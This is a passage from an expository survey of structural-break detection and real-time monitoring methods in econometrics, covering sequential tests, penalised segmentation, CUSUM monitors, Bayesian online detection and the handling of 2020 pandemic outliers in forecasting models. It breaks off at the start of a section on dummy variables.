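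Economists disagree about whether to correct for running several tests in a row. Boldea and Hall recommend a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, each uses a 1 percent level, and the chance of any false rejection is at most 5 percent. Kim and colleagues hold that the sequence already keeps the overall error rate at or below the level of each test. Their reasoning is plausible in large samples, because the procedure stops at the first failure to reject, so it finds too many breaks only if it falsely rejects at the true number. But with a fixed 5 percent level, some risk of finding an extra break remains however long the sample is. The stricter level reduces that risk but misses more real breaks.

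The number of breaks found can also depend on how the model is specified. When Ditzen and colleagues let the constant in their national model change as well as the slope, they found one break instead of two. With data for US states and territories, they reported four. The test of two breaks against three narrowly failed to reject two (10.88 against a critical value of 11.14), but the test of three against four rejected three easily. Stopping at the first failure to reject would have given two breaks.

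### Penalties and random intervals

Penalised segmentation does without a sequence of tests and charges a fixed price for each break. The computer minimises

(total cost of all segments) + β × (number of change-points)

where the cost could be the sum of squared residuals and the user chooses β. Killick and colleagues introduced a fast algorithm for this, PELT (pruned exact linear time), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). PELT finds the exact minimum but permanently discards any date that can no longer be the most recent change-point. According to *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014), its expected running time grows in proportion to the length of the series if, among other conditions, the number of change-points does too. In the worst case it grows with the square of the length.

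For a few hundred months of data, the choice of the penalty β matters far more than speed. A single month 60 standard deviations from the mean, like those in the worst-hit US series of 2020, adds about 3,600 to the sum of squared errors, measured in units of the normal variance. Common penalties are a small multiple of the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 6 for 396 months. Without a minimum segment length, PELT would therefore make that month a regime of its own, with a change-point on either side, even if it were only an outlier. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) covers an extension that finds the change-points for a whole range of β at once, so the user can check which breaks remain under a larger penalty.

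Binary segmentation is a simpler method that tests the whole sample for one break, splits the sample there and repeats the test on each part. Because it starts by looking for a single break, it can miss changes that later reverse. Wild binary segmentation reduces this problem by running the test on many randomly chosen intervals, some of which are likely to contain only one of the changes. Jiang, Zhao and Shao (2020), in *Time Series Analysis of COVID-19 Infection Curve*, used a variant called narrowest-over-threshold, which picks the shortest interval whose test statistic exceeds a set threshold. They drew 300 random intervals for each series to date changes in the growth of Covid cases and deaths in 30 countries.

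### When a burst of volatility looks like a break

The tabulated critical values for the sup-Wald and Bai–Perron tests assume that if the coefficients are constant, the variances of the predictors and errors are too. Those variances changed sharply during the pandemic, and a change in variance alone can produce a significant result.

Suppose the mean of a series never changes, but the standard deviation of its shocks rises from 1 to 5 for the last 80 of 400 months. A Chow test for a shift in the mean compares the averages of the two segments. The true variance of their difference is 1/320 + 25/80, or about 0.316. But the test uses the average variance over all 400 months, which is 5.8, and so puts the variance of the difference at only 5.8 × (1/320 + 1/80), or about 0.091. The statistic is about 3.5 times too large on average, and a test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time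 does so 29 percent of the time. (If the longer segment is the volatile one, the error goes the other way and the test misses real breaks.)

Using a separate variance estimate for each segment corrects this when testing a single known date, but it doesn't correct the critical value for a search over many dates. That value depends on how the test statistics at different dates are correlated, which changes when a few months account for most of the variance.

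A wild bootstrap replaces the tabulated critical value with one that reflects the volatility in the actual data. Boldea and Hall describe it as follows:

1. Estimate the model on the full sample with no breaks, and save the fitted coefficients and residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest choice is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
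3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values to create an artificial series. If the model contains lags, either keep the original lagged values or rebuild the series one period at a time from its actual starting values.
4. Run the whole search for breaks on the artificial series and record the largest statistic.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The level that only 5 percent of the artificial statistics exceed is the critical value.

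In every artificial series, April 2020 still has a huge residual, though its sign may change, and the coefficients are constant by construction. The recorded statistics therefore show how large the maximum can get from volatility alone. If the statistic from the real data is much larger, changing volatility is unlikely to explain it. Boldea and Hall recommend using the bootstrap even when the variance is constant, because in simulations it is more accurate than the tables in ordinary-sized samples.

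The proof that the bootstrap works for several breaks assumes that errors can't be predicted from their own past, which rules out the autocorrelated errors common in forecasts several months ahead. The bootstrap also needs enough volatile months. If three residuals dominate the statistic, flipping their signs gives eight combinations, but reversing all three at once leaves the statistic unchanged, so there are effectively four possible outcomes, too few for a sensible 5 percent critical value. Multiplying the residuals by random numbers from a normal distribution, instead of flipping their signs, gives a smoother result, but it still depends on three months.

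Another approach is to test for changes in the coefficients and variances together. The software of Kim and colleagues does this for systems of equations, then checks whether the volatilities, correlations or coefficients changed at each break. In a model of monthly inflation in four economies from 1973 to 2007, they found that volatilities and coefficients changed in 1983 and 1991, and volatilities and correlations in 1999. The same distinction would be useful for 2020, but their critical values for variance changes assume normally distributed errors, and movements of 60 standard deviations are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

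Even tests designed for changing variances can raise too many false alarms. In *Detecting Multiple Change Points in Linear Models with Heteroscedastic Errors*, Horváth, Rice and Zhao (2025) simulated samples of 125 observations in which the error variance changed twice, for example from 0.5 to 5 and then to 1. One of their own tests had close to the intended false-alarm rate, and another was slightly too cautious. A likelihood-ratio test that allows for variance breaks had too many false alarms in every design they tried.

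### Why March 2020 was out of reach until 2025

The 15 percent minimum applies to the last regime as well as the first, so the Bai–Perron procedure cannot place a break in the final 15 percent of the sample. To see what this means for the pandemic, number the months so that January 1990 is 1. February 2020, the last month before a break in March, is then month 362. If the sample has T months, a break after month 362 is admissible only if

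362 ≤ 0.85 × T

which requires T to be at least 425.9. Month 426 is June 2025. By then the new regime would contain 64 months, just over 15 percent of the sample. (If March 2020 counts as the last month of the old regime, the answer is August 2025.)

A longer history makes the wait longer, because 15 percent of a longer sample is more months:

| Data begin | Minimum regime length | Earliest sample end that admits the break |
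|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 15% | December 2021 |
| January 1990 | 5% | October 2021 |
| January 1990 | 10% | July 2023 |
| January 1990 | 15% | June 2025 |
| January 1990 | 20% | September 2027 |
| January 1960 | 15% | October 2030 |

Kim and colleagues recommend a minimum regime length of 10 to 20 percent of the sample. A lower minimum allows a recent break to be included sooner, but it leaves fewer observations for estimating the last regime and raises the critical values.

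An economist who runs the procedure too soon after a break may miss it or misdate it. With data from January 1990 to December 2022, the old regime can end no later than December 2017. If the pandemic changed the coefficients, the best-fitting break may well fall at or near that limit, more than two years before the first lockdown. An estimated date at the edge of the permitted range is therefore a warning sign. Other tests can detect breaks near the end of a sample, but they are somewhat less reliable.

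The minimum length also rules out short regimes in the middle of the sample. With 426 months, every regime must last at least 64 months, or more than five years, so the procedure can find a lasting change or no change, but it could never isolate the 2020–2022 restrictions as a separate regime with the old coefficients returning afterwards. Testing for a temporary change requires a much smaller minimum length or a method that permits breaks close together. Boldea and Hall suggest mixed-integer programming or the adaptive lasso, which penalises changes in the coefficients from one period to the next.

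### Breaks in US and euro-area data

Horváth and colleagues applied their tests to monthly US GDP growth, industrial production, nonfarm employment and consumer price inflation. They predicted each series from the previous month's value of a single factor that summarises real activity and employment in a panel of 134 indicators. The sample had 357 observations from January 1993 to December 2022.

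Horváth and colleagues start from the residuals of a regression on the full sample. They multiply each residual by that month's predictors and keep a running total (CUSUM). If the coefficients are constant, the total fluctuates around zero, but if they change, it drifts away and turns at the change-point. The total is scaled by an estimate of its variance that allows volatility to change over time. They don't require each regime to cover at least 15 percent of the sample, a rule that would have excluded any regime that began after July 2018.

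They used two versions of the test, which combine the evidence from the constant and the slope in different ways, and searched for further breaks by binary segmentation. Each date in the table is the last month of the old regime:

| Series | More cautious test | More sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | July 2009, **February 2020** | January 1997, October 2003, January 2009, **April 2021** |
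| Industrial production | December 2008 | March 2003, August 2008, July 2014 |
| Employment | June 2000, **July 2020** | April 2001, February 2011, **December 2020** |
| Consumer prices | None | None |

Both tests detect a break during the pandemic for GDP growth and employment, so changing volatility does not seem to explain every apparent break in 2020. Neither test detects a break for industrial production or consumer prices.

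The dates are less convincing. The two tests disagree by 14 months for GDP growth and by five months for employment, which is a long time when restrictions were changing every few weeks. The estimated coefficients are also unstable. In the more cautious version, the factor's coefficient in the employment equation went from −0.17 to −0.52 after July 2020, while in the more sensitive version it went from −0.10 to −0.22 after December 2020. The last regimes contain only 20 to 34 months of data, and the sample ends in 2022, too early to tell whether the new coefficients lasted or the old ones returned.

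Other methods also find breaks in 2020. *On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series* (2026) covers more than 100 US monthly series from 1998 to 2022 and dates a change in their autocovariances to June 2020. An autocovariance depends on both the size of the shocks and their persistence. In a first-order autoregression, the one-month autocovariance is φσ²/(1 − φ²), so a rise in σ, the standard deviation of the shocks, changes it even if the coefficient φ stays the same. The June 2020 change could therefore reflect a burst of volatility with no change in coefficients.

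*Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) reports breaks in the loadings of a factor model for the euro area at 2009:1 and 2020:2, where a test rejected stable loadings at the 5 percent level. A break in the loadings is closer to a change in economic relationships, but an extra factor that appears only during the pandemic could produce the same result. A model that omits this factor would account for its effects by changing the loadings on the other factors.

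### Why many series can date a break more precisely

With a single series, the date of a break can remain uncertain however long the sample is. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation of the shocks, and we know the old and new means exactly. To decide whether the change came before or after a particular month, we can only check which mean that month's observation is closer to. We will choose wrongly if the shock that month is more than half a standard deviation in the wrong direction, which happens 31 percent of the time. Another 20 years of data would improve estimates of the two means but would not make that month easier to classify.

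More series help if they all break at the same time. With 61 series and independent shocks, we can average 61 observations for the same month, and the chance of being misled falls to about 1 in 20,000. This is why econometricians can consistently estimate the actual break date in a panel, which follows many units such as countries over time. In a single series, they can consistently estimate only the date's position as a fraction of the sample.

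The estimated date of a break and its confidence interval can differ substantially depending on which coefficients are allowed to change. Using 199 quarters of data on US output, house prices and interest rates, Kim and colleagues dated a break to the fourth quarter of 1982, with a 95 percent confidence interval from late 1980 to late 1984. When they allowed only the house-price coefficients to change, the estimate moved to early 1985 and the interval widened to ten years.

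In *Structural Breaks in Interactive Effects Panels*, Karavias, Narayan and Westerlund (2021) tested whether stock markets' response to pandemic news had changed, and dated the break. They used 38 weeks of stock returns from 61 countries, from 3 January to 25 September 2020. Their predictors included changes in cases, deaths, economic support and an index of either restrictions or the overall government response. They also controlled for exchange rates, market volatility, world returns and US interest rates.

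Sup-Wald tests with 15 percent trimming on three versions of the model, each with a different government-response index, gave statistics of 31.2, 24.1 and 24.1, all significant at the 1 percent level. In every version the estimated break fell in the week ending 5 April 2020, and the 95 percent interval ran from the week ending 29 March to the week ending 12 April. The formula for the interval always adds one week on each side, so it cannot give a narrower one. Tests on the weeks before and after found no further breaks.

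Before the break, a ten-point increase in the stringency of restrictions (on a scale of 0 to 100) went with a weekly return about 0.8 percentage points lower. Afterwards the estimated effect was close to zero, and the effects of cases, deaths and economic support also became statistically insignificant. Karavias and colleagues suggest that the bond-buying programmes that central banks announced in the second half of March caused the change. The timing fits, but they present this as speculation, and many other things happened in those weeks.

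Stock markets around the world react to the same news, so the shocks in this panel were not independent, unlike those in the simple calculation above. Karavias and colleagues dealt with this by adding the cross-country averages of the predictors to the regression, which removes the influence of common factors if the averages track them well enough. They also assumed that the response changed in the same week everywhere.

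That assumption is reasonable for global stock markets but less so for employment or consumer spending, because countries and US states closed and reopened at different times. If break dates differ across places, a panel model that assumes one common date can give a narrow confidence interval around a date that is wrong for most of them.

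## Detecting a break while the data are still arriving

The Bai–Perron procedure could not detect a break in March 2020 until five years later, too late for a forecaster in the middle of 2020. Sequential monitoring, which checks a model again each time a new figure arrives, can raise an alarm within months, or immediately if the change is enormous. However, faster methods give more false alarms, and an alarm doesn't show what kind of change has occurred.

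### Why retesting every month raises false alarms

Retesting every month raises the false-alarm rate for the same reason that searching over many dates does. Suppose the model is correct, and each month the forecaster averages all the forecast errors since monitoring began and checks whether the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, an ordinary 5 percent test. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 19 percent after ten months and 32 percent after 50. If the forecaster never stops, a false alarm is certain. Ordinary break tests don't account for this repeated testing, as Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) point out in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*.

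There are two common ways to control false alarms. Econometricians usually cap the probability of ever raising one, often at 5 percent, by using larger critical values. In industrial quality control, E. S. Page proposed in 1954 comparing the average time until a false alarm with the average time until a real change is detected. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work on sequential statistics, explains that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes long delays in detection.

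### The CUSUM monitor

The running totals (CUSUMs) that economists use to find breaks in a completed sample also work for monitoring. The economist estimates the model on a training sample of m months, assumed to contain no break, and keeps those coefficients fixed. The economist then adds each new month's forecast error to a running total and signals a break when the total's absolute value first crosses a boundary.

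Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, work with this boundary for month k of monitoring:

c·σ·√m·(1 + k/m)·(k/(m + k))^η

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, adjusted for any autocorrelation, and η is a weight the economist chooses. A larger η lowers the boundary in the early months relative to later ones. The constant c limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

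With η = 0 and a 5 percent cap, c is about 2.24. For a training sample of 120 months and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the boundary starts near 25 and reaches 27 after a year. By then, the total of 12 ordinary errors has a standard deviation of only about 3.6 (including the uncertainty in the training estimate), and the boundary is more than seven times that. The boundary has to be this far out because the guarantee also covers all future months. A shift of one standard deviation at the start of monitoring adds 1 a month to the total on average and takes about 31 months to reach the boundary. A shift half that size takes nearly seven years.

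Detection is slower still if the shift comes later. After five years without a break, the boundary has risen to 37, and a shift of one standard deviation takes about 47 months to detect. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, attribute this delay to the errors from before the break, which add noise to the total but no information about the break. They add up the errors backwards from the latest month, so the informative ones come first. For real-time use, they repeat this calculation each month and find much shorter delays than with the conventional monitor.

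Detection is also faster when the limit on the risk of a false alarm covers a shorter period. Horváth and Trapani (2023), in *Real-time monitoring with RCA models*, derive boundaries for monitoring that stops after a short, fixed period and then restarts. In the simple example, keeping the risk to 5 percent over only 12 months requires a flat boundary of about 7.8, which a shift of one standard deviation reaches in eight months. But each yearly restart brings a new 5 percent risk, so the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is about 40 percent.

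The choice of η matters as well. Ghezzi and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations for each setting, and these are their results with 500 training periods:

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Median delay, early break | Median delay, late break |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.25 | 2.0% | 15 periods | 30 periods |
| η = 0.75 | 3.0% | 3 periods | 84 periods |
| Five weights combined | 4.8% | 4 periods | 28 periods |

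The early break came almost as soon as monitoring began, and the late one about 500 periods afterwards. No single weight was fastest in both cases, but a monitor that raises the alarm when any of five weighted totals crosses its boundary did well in both. The delays depend on the size of the simulated breaks, so the comparison between monitors is more useful than the exact delays. A training sample of 500 months would cover almost 42 years, which is longer than most forecasters would trust to be free of breaks.

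A running total of forecast errors also misses slope changes that leave the average error at zero. Otto and Breitung therefore multiply each error by that month's predictors and monitor a separate running total for each predictor.

### How long a shift takes to flag

Page's version of the CUSUM resets to zero whenever the evidence for a shift runs out, so quiet years before the break don't slow it down. To look for an upward shift of δ standard deviations, let z_t be the forecast error in month t, measured in standard deviations, and calculate

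S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − δ/2)

The method signals a break when S passes a threshold, here 5. A mirror-image total detects downward shifts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on quality control, gives the same rule of subtracting half the shift to be detected. In normal months the subtraction pulls S back towards zero. After the shift, z averages δ, so S rises by δ/2 a month on average and needs about 5/(δ/2) = 10/δ months to reach the threshold.

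A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 20 months to detect. If forecast errors for monthly job growth have a standard deviation of 100,000, a shortfall of that size is 50,000 jobs a month, or about a million jobs by the time it is detected. A shift of 60 standard deviations, the size of the worst movements in spring 2020, takes one month to detect.

The forecaster doesn't know δ in advance, however. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) warns that a poor guess can greatly reduce the chance of detection. The table compares the 10/δ rule, which assumes a correct guess, with figures that the software company JMP publishes for a two-sided monitor that always subtracts 0.5, the right amount for a shift of one standard deviation:

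| Actual shift, in standard deviations | Months to detect, correct guess (10/δ) | Months to detect, always subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 38 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

JMP's monitor gives a false alarm every 465 periods on average, or about once in 39 years of monthly data. That rate implies roughly a 23 percent chance of a false alarm within ten years. A forecaster who watches 20 series should expect one every two years if the series are independent.

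Detecting a half-standard-deviation shift with a 20-month delay also means more false alarms, because subtracting only 0.25 a month lets ordinary noise build up more easily. A standard approximation puts the average time to a false alarm at about 70 months for a two-sided monitor. Raising the threshold to about 8.4 brings the false-alarm rate back down to JMP's level but lengthens the delay to roughly 30 months.

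### Testing only the last few months

The tests for a completed sample need many observations after the break because their critical values rely on averages over them. Andrews developed a test that needs only a few observations after the suspected break, and possibly just one (*End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, 2002; journal version 2003).

The test compares the last few months with every earlier stretch of the same length. In a simple version, with 120 earlier months and three new ones, it works like this:

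1. Estimate the model and add up the squared residuals for the last three months.
2. Do the same for months 1 to 3, months 2 to 4, and so on through the earlier data, which gives 118 totals.
3. Take the level that only 5 percent of these totals exceed as the critical value. The latest total has to be larger than all but about five of the earlier ones.

Finding the critical value this way is a form of subsampling. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* uses the same sum of squared residuals to check whether a long-run relationship between trending series has broken down. Subsampling does not require normally distributed errors, and the short stretches preserve any autocorrelation. Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Tests for an end-of-sample bubble in financial time series*, add that subsampling copes with volatility that rises and falls over time. Andrews does assume that the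 series was stationary before the suspected break.

The test has low power because three months of data contain little information. With independent normal errors, the simple version detects a shift of one standard deviation only about 27 percent of the time and a shift of half a standard deviation 10 percent of the time, barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate. A longer earlier sample gives a more precise critical value but adds nothing to the evidence from the last three months. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence of stability, and a forecaster who repeats the test every month faces the multiple-testing problem again.

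The pandemic made this test even less useful for detecting later breaks. Suppose the 120 earlier months include March to August 2020. Eight of the 118 stretches, or nearly 7 percent, then include at least one of those six months, so the critical value comes from the pandemic months. Only another disturbance on a similar scale would be significant. Leaving those months out of the comparison solves the problem, but the forecaster must first decide that they were exceptional.

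### Bayesian online detection

The methods so far give an alarm or no alarm. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for every possible date of the last change-point and update these probabilities with each observation. They express this date as the run length r, the number of observations since the change-point. Each month r either grows by one or, if the next observation will begin a new regime, drops to zero.

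Let π(r) be the probability density that the model gave the new figure, based only on the last r observations, and let H be the hazard rate, the probability that a regime ends in a given month. The update is

new weight on r + 1 = P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

new weight on 0 = H × the sum of P(r) × π(r) over all r

Dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. The recursion needs only last month's probabilities and the data for each possible run, not a list of past break dates. If H is constant at 1/λ, regimes last λ months on average.

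The hazard rate determines how much evidence the method needs. Suppose the old regime is long and well estimated, and predicts forecast errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new regime could have almost any mean, so the prediction for its first observation is much wider, with a standard deviation of 10. The probability that a new regime has just begun is then:

| Average regime length | After an error of 3 standard deviations | After an error of 4 standard deviations |
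|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 27% | 92% |
| 120 months | 7% | 70% |
| 480 months | 2% | 36% |

A typical macroeconomic sample contains too few breaks to give much evidence about which row is right, and forecasters who disagree about H can draw opposite conclusions from the same figure. H hardly matters for an error of 60 standard deviations, because the probability is practically 1 in every row.

That certainty is misleading because the model in this example allows only two explanations, the old regime or a new one. It therefore treats a single outlier as a short regime of its own, as PELT can. Adams and MacKay also assume that the parameters of successive regimes are independent, so after a break the model starts again from its prior instead of returning to the pre-pandemic estimates. If the old relationships resumed after 2020, this discards decades of useful data.

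The kind of break the method finds also depends on what the user lets change. Adams and MacKay applied it to daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from 1972 to 1975. They fixed the mean at zero and let only the variance shift, so a location shift in those returns would have shown up as a change in variance.

### Classifying a break from one or two observations

Anyone forecasting in April 2020 knew about the shutdown from the news and the weekly unemployment claims, without a change-point detector. They needed to know what kind of change it was, but they could not tell from one observation.

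Take a series without persistence that jumps 60 standard deviations above its mean. Before the jump, we could have described an outlier, a location shift and a rise in volatility so that each predicted a movement of about this size with the same probability. The jump then leaves their relative probabilities exactly as they were. The second observation helps because the predictions now differ:

| Explanation | Prediction for the next month |
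|---|---|
| Outlier | Near 0, give or take 1 |
| Location shift | Near 60, give or take 1.4 |
| Higher volatility | Centred on 0, give or take 60 |

A value of 0.5 in the next month would favour an outlier over higher volatility by about 50 to 1 and practically rule out a location shift. A value of 59 would favour a location shift over higher volatility by a similar margin. A value of 30 would fit higher volatility or, if we allow for persistence, a single huge shock that had half faded, but it would not fit an outlier or a completed shift.

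US unemployment in 2020 was closer to this case. The official rate fell only slightly in May, which ruled out a one-month outlier in the level but was compatible with a lasting rise, a slowly fading shock or high volatility. By October it was less than half its April level, so a lasting rise to anything near that level was no longer plausible. Ruling this out took six months of data on one of the largest movements ever recorded, and smaller changes would normally take longer. Eklund and colleagues similarly note that CUSUM methods can detect many kinds of break, but that the cause is hard to identify afterwards.

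### Monitoring through the reopening

Lasting changes during the reopening were harder to detect, because a shift in average growth or in a slope coefficient could be small relative to monthly noise. The pandemic data also made the monitors less sensitive. If one month that is 60 standard deviations from the mean is added to a training sample of 240 ordinary months, the estimated standard deviation rises from 1 to about 4. A shift of one original standard deviation is then only a quarter of the new estimate. Under the rule that detection takes 10/δ months, where δ is the shift in estimated standard deviations, the delay rises from 10 months to 40.

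Restarting a monitor after its first alarm is also difficult. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) describes many monitoring methods that detect at most one change and then stop. A forecaster who restarted such a monitor in, say, January 2021 needed a new training sample without breaks, but the previous ten months were among the least stable on record. The forecaster could have gone back to the coefficients from before 2020, but only by assuming that the old regime had resumed, which was in dispute.

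Much of the recent work on fast monitoring tests methods on other kinds of data. Otto and Breitung monitored coronavirus infections, and Horváth and Trapani used Covid hospitalisations and house prices. Ghezzi and colleagues measured detection delays and false-alarm rates in simulations.

Cavallo and García Zavaleta (2023), in *Detecting Structural Breaks in Inflation Trends*, measured how long it took to detect a break in pandemic-era inflation data. They used daily price indices from PriceStats, a private firm in which Cavallo holds shares, based on prices collected from the websites of large retailers. A test for a single break dated a slowdown in US inflation to 14 June 2022. The test could identify the break within two weeks using six months of daily history, whereas with the monthly consumer price index it needed about three months of new data and more than a year and a half of history.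 The daily indices are often less volatile than the official monthly data, which makes a given shift larger relative to the noise.

Cavallo and García Zavaleta took their critical values from tables meant for a single test, so anyone who reran the test every day would get more false alarms than the stated rate. They also found that fuel prices caused most of the June break, and they doubted that the break was a reliable sign of a lasting slowdown. When they looked at how many categories of spending had slowed, the turning point came three months later, in mid-September, so much of the time saved by detecting the break early went into finding out whether it was broad enough to matter.

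*Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) addresses the easier task of detecting recessions, which needn't involve a structural break, from GDP figures as first published. It builds 4,356 indicators, combines them with different thresholds, and compares the results with the official US recession dates. Two of the resulting rules had detection errors with a standard deviation of less than three months, which measures how consistent the timing was, not the average delay. Because these two rules were chosen from thousands using only a few recessions, they will probably perform less well in future.

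Even with hindsight, methods can give different results about whether a break occurred. *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) analyses US inflation from January 1983 to September 2023 and finds changes in its mean around the surge of 2021–2022. Horváth, Rice and Zhao found no break in consumer prices, but they tested for a change in the link between inflation and economic activity, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. A forecaster monitoring inflation in 2021 would have had to choose between these definitions of a break before the first alarm.

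## Leaving out the pandemic months or absorbing them with dummy variables

The simplest way to stop a few extreme months from distorting a model is to estimate it without them. An economist can end the estimation sample before the pandemic, or skip the worst months and use the data on either side. Both choices assume that the shock, though enormous, was temporary and left the old relationships intact. If the pandemic changed those relationships, the economist should instead keep the recent months and give less weight to older data. Schorfheide and Song (2020), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, considered this but judged it infeasible, because their model had many parameters and only the figures from April 2020 onwards reflected the pandemic. This was part of the reason for leaving the months out.

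### An unmodified VAR in real time

Schorfheide and Song had developed their VAR before the pandemic and deliberately kept its design. It combines eight monthly US series (unemployment, hours worked, consumer prices, industrial production, consumption, two interest rates and share prices) with three quarterly ones (GDP, fixed investment and government spending). The model is monthly and treats each quarterly figure as the average of three unobserved monthly values, so new data on industrial production, for example, update the estimate of GDP before the official figure appears. It has six lags and uses data from 1964 onward. For their main forecasts, Schorfheide and Song estimated the coefficients from the data available in January 2020 and did not re-estimate them afterwards.

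In the July 2020 version of the paper, the median forecast based on data available at the end of April put GDP in late 2021 about 5 percent below its level two years earlier. A month later, with the April figures available, the forecast shortfall was more than 20 percent. At the end of June it was 15 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 percent to roughly zero.

These forecasts were so pessimistic because the series enter the model in levels and the estimated coefficients make them highly persistent. Output had been slow to return to its previous path after earlier recessions, so the model forecast a lasting loss from the collapse of April 2020. Schorfheide and Song wrote that it was not yet clear whether the loss would last or the economy could restart quickly.

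Schorfheide and Song (2021) compared 17 months of these forecasts with the median forecasts from the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. At the end of April 2020, the VAR predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8 percent in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2 percent, but GDP fell by 9.4 percent and unemployment averaged 13.1 percent. The survey panel, who had an extra week or two and could use their own judgement, came much closer on GDP. In May the VAR was too pessimistic, predicting that unemployment would stay above 13 percent until the end of 2021, when in fact it fell below 6 percent.

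From July 2020 the VAR was about as accurate as the survey, and it was more accurate for GDP and industrial production over the following year. In July it predicted that GDP would regain its late-2019 level in the second half of 2021, while the survey median was 3 to 5 percent lower. Its July unemployment forecast was still too high, and the outcome fell outside the 90 percent interval. Both the VAR and the survey missed the rise in inflation, predicting about 2 percent throughout 2021.

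The good forecasts for output are some evidence that the old relationships resumed, since the coefficients were estimated only on pre-pandemic data. But this evidence is limited, because Schorfheide and Song had only six surveys to compare with, they judged accuracy from plots, and all the forecasts concern the same recovery.

Ending the sample in January 2020 discards more data every year, so they recommend dropping only March to June 2020 and using the months after that. In January and July 2021, this gave almost the same median forecasts as the sample ending in January 2020, with slightly wider intervals. Using every month also gave similar medians, but the intervals were wider still because the extreme months raised the estimated size of ordinary shocks.

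That similarity is surprising given how badly the same months distorted Lenza and Primiceri's VAR. One plausible reason is that Schorfheide and Song fixed the strength of their prior in advance, so the extreme data could not loosen it. Even in their model, including the April figures in the estimation sample greatly changed the May 2020 forecast. The median forecast for GDP at the end of the year was more than 40 percent below the pre-pandemic level with those figures and about 20 percent below it without them.

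### The forecast still starts from the outlier

Schorfheide and Song's poor June forecast and good July forecast used the same coefficients and differed only in the data at the forecast origin. By the end of July the model had the June figures and second-quarter GDP, so its forecast no longer started from the bottom of the collapse.

A month left out of the estimation sample can still affect the forecast. In the autoregression, with a mean of zero, the forecast h months ahead is φ^h · y(T). Suppose φ is 0.9 and the latest observation, y(T), is 60 standard deviations below the mean. The forecast is −54 for one month ahead and still about −17 for 12 months ahead. Estimating φ from 50 years of data that end in 2019 does not prevent this, because the formula still includes y(T).

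The forecast of −54 is right if a huge shock hit the series and is fading at the usual pace, but if y(T) was an outlier, the right forecast is close to zero. An economist who replaces y(T) with a more normal value is therefore assuming that it was an outlier, which is a stronger assumption than stable coefficients.

### Treating outliers as missing data

Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, tested a method that deals with the estimation sample and the forecast origin together. They used a VAR with 12 lags and 16 monthly US series from March 1959 to March 2021. The method has three steps:

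1. Flag every observation that is more than five interquartile ranges from the median of its series. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data. For a normal distribution, five of them is about 6.7 standard deviations.)
2. Treat the flagged values as missing, and let the model draw plausible replacements from the other series and the neighbouring months.
3. Estimate the coefficients and make the forecasts from the completed data.

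In the autoregression, the forecast becomes φ^h times the expected value of y(T) given the remaining data. If y(T) isn't flagged, nothing changes.

The rule treats each series separately, which can give odd results. Payroll employment fell by about 15 percent in April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous record, and the rule flags its growth rate. But it doesn't flag the unemployment rate, which jumped to almost 15 percent, because unemployment varies a lot over the decades and so has a large interquartile range. With a median of 5.6 percent and an interquartile range of 2 points, for example, the threshold would be 15.6 percent. The model then has to fill in a missing value for job growth in a month when its data still include the jump in unemployment.

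Models with many series have the same difficulty. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) reports that the first principal component of a large US data set (the weighted average that captures most of the common movement) still fell enormously after 40 outlying observations from 2020 were dropped. This is probably because so many series fell together that the declines too small to count as outliers were enough to produce the collapse.

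*Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) offers a blunter option, treating all real-activity data for 2020 and 2021 as missing and filling them in from financial series and prices. This removes the collapse more thoroughly, but the estimates reflect the output that share prices and inflation would normally imply, not what firms produced. Users can also leave the Covid months as they are, and the paper warns that treating them as scattered outliers could discard useful information about the current state of the economy.

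The missing-data method gave Carriero and colleagues much more sensible forecasts than a VAR with constant volatility, but its density forecasts were mostly too narrow. The method treats the flagged observations as missing, so they don't inform the model's estimate of how large shocks can be, and the forecasts make no allowance for similarly extreme months in the future.

To measure how much dropping the outliers worsened the forecasts, they summed the log probability density that each model gave to the next month's data. For forecasts made from March 2020 to February 2021, the missing-data version scored 740 log points below the same model with the outliers left in. About 670 of those points come from the first four months, and a method that deletes extreme observations is bound to predict them badly. But the gap persisted from July onwards at about 8 log points a month, so the missing-data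 version gave the outcomes roughly 4,000 times less probability density each month.

The intervals were too narrow only in some cases. For unemployment, the missing-data intervals in September and December 2020 were wider than those from Carriero and colleagues' preferred model, which allows brief jumps in volatility. In the volatile decade from 1975 to 1984, treating outliers as missing slightly improved the score.

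### One dummy variable for each month

A dummy variable equals 1 in a chosen month and 0 in every other. Adding one for April 2020 to the autoregression gives

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + d·D(t) + ε(t)

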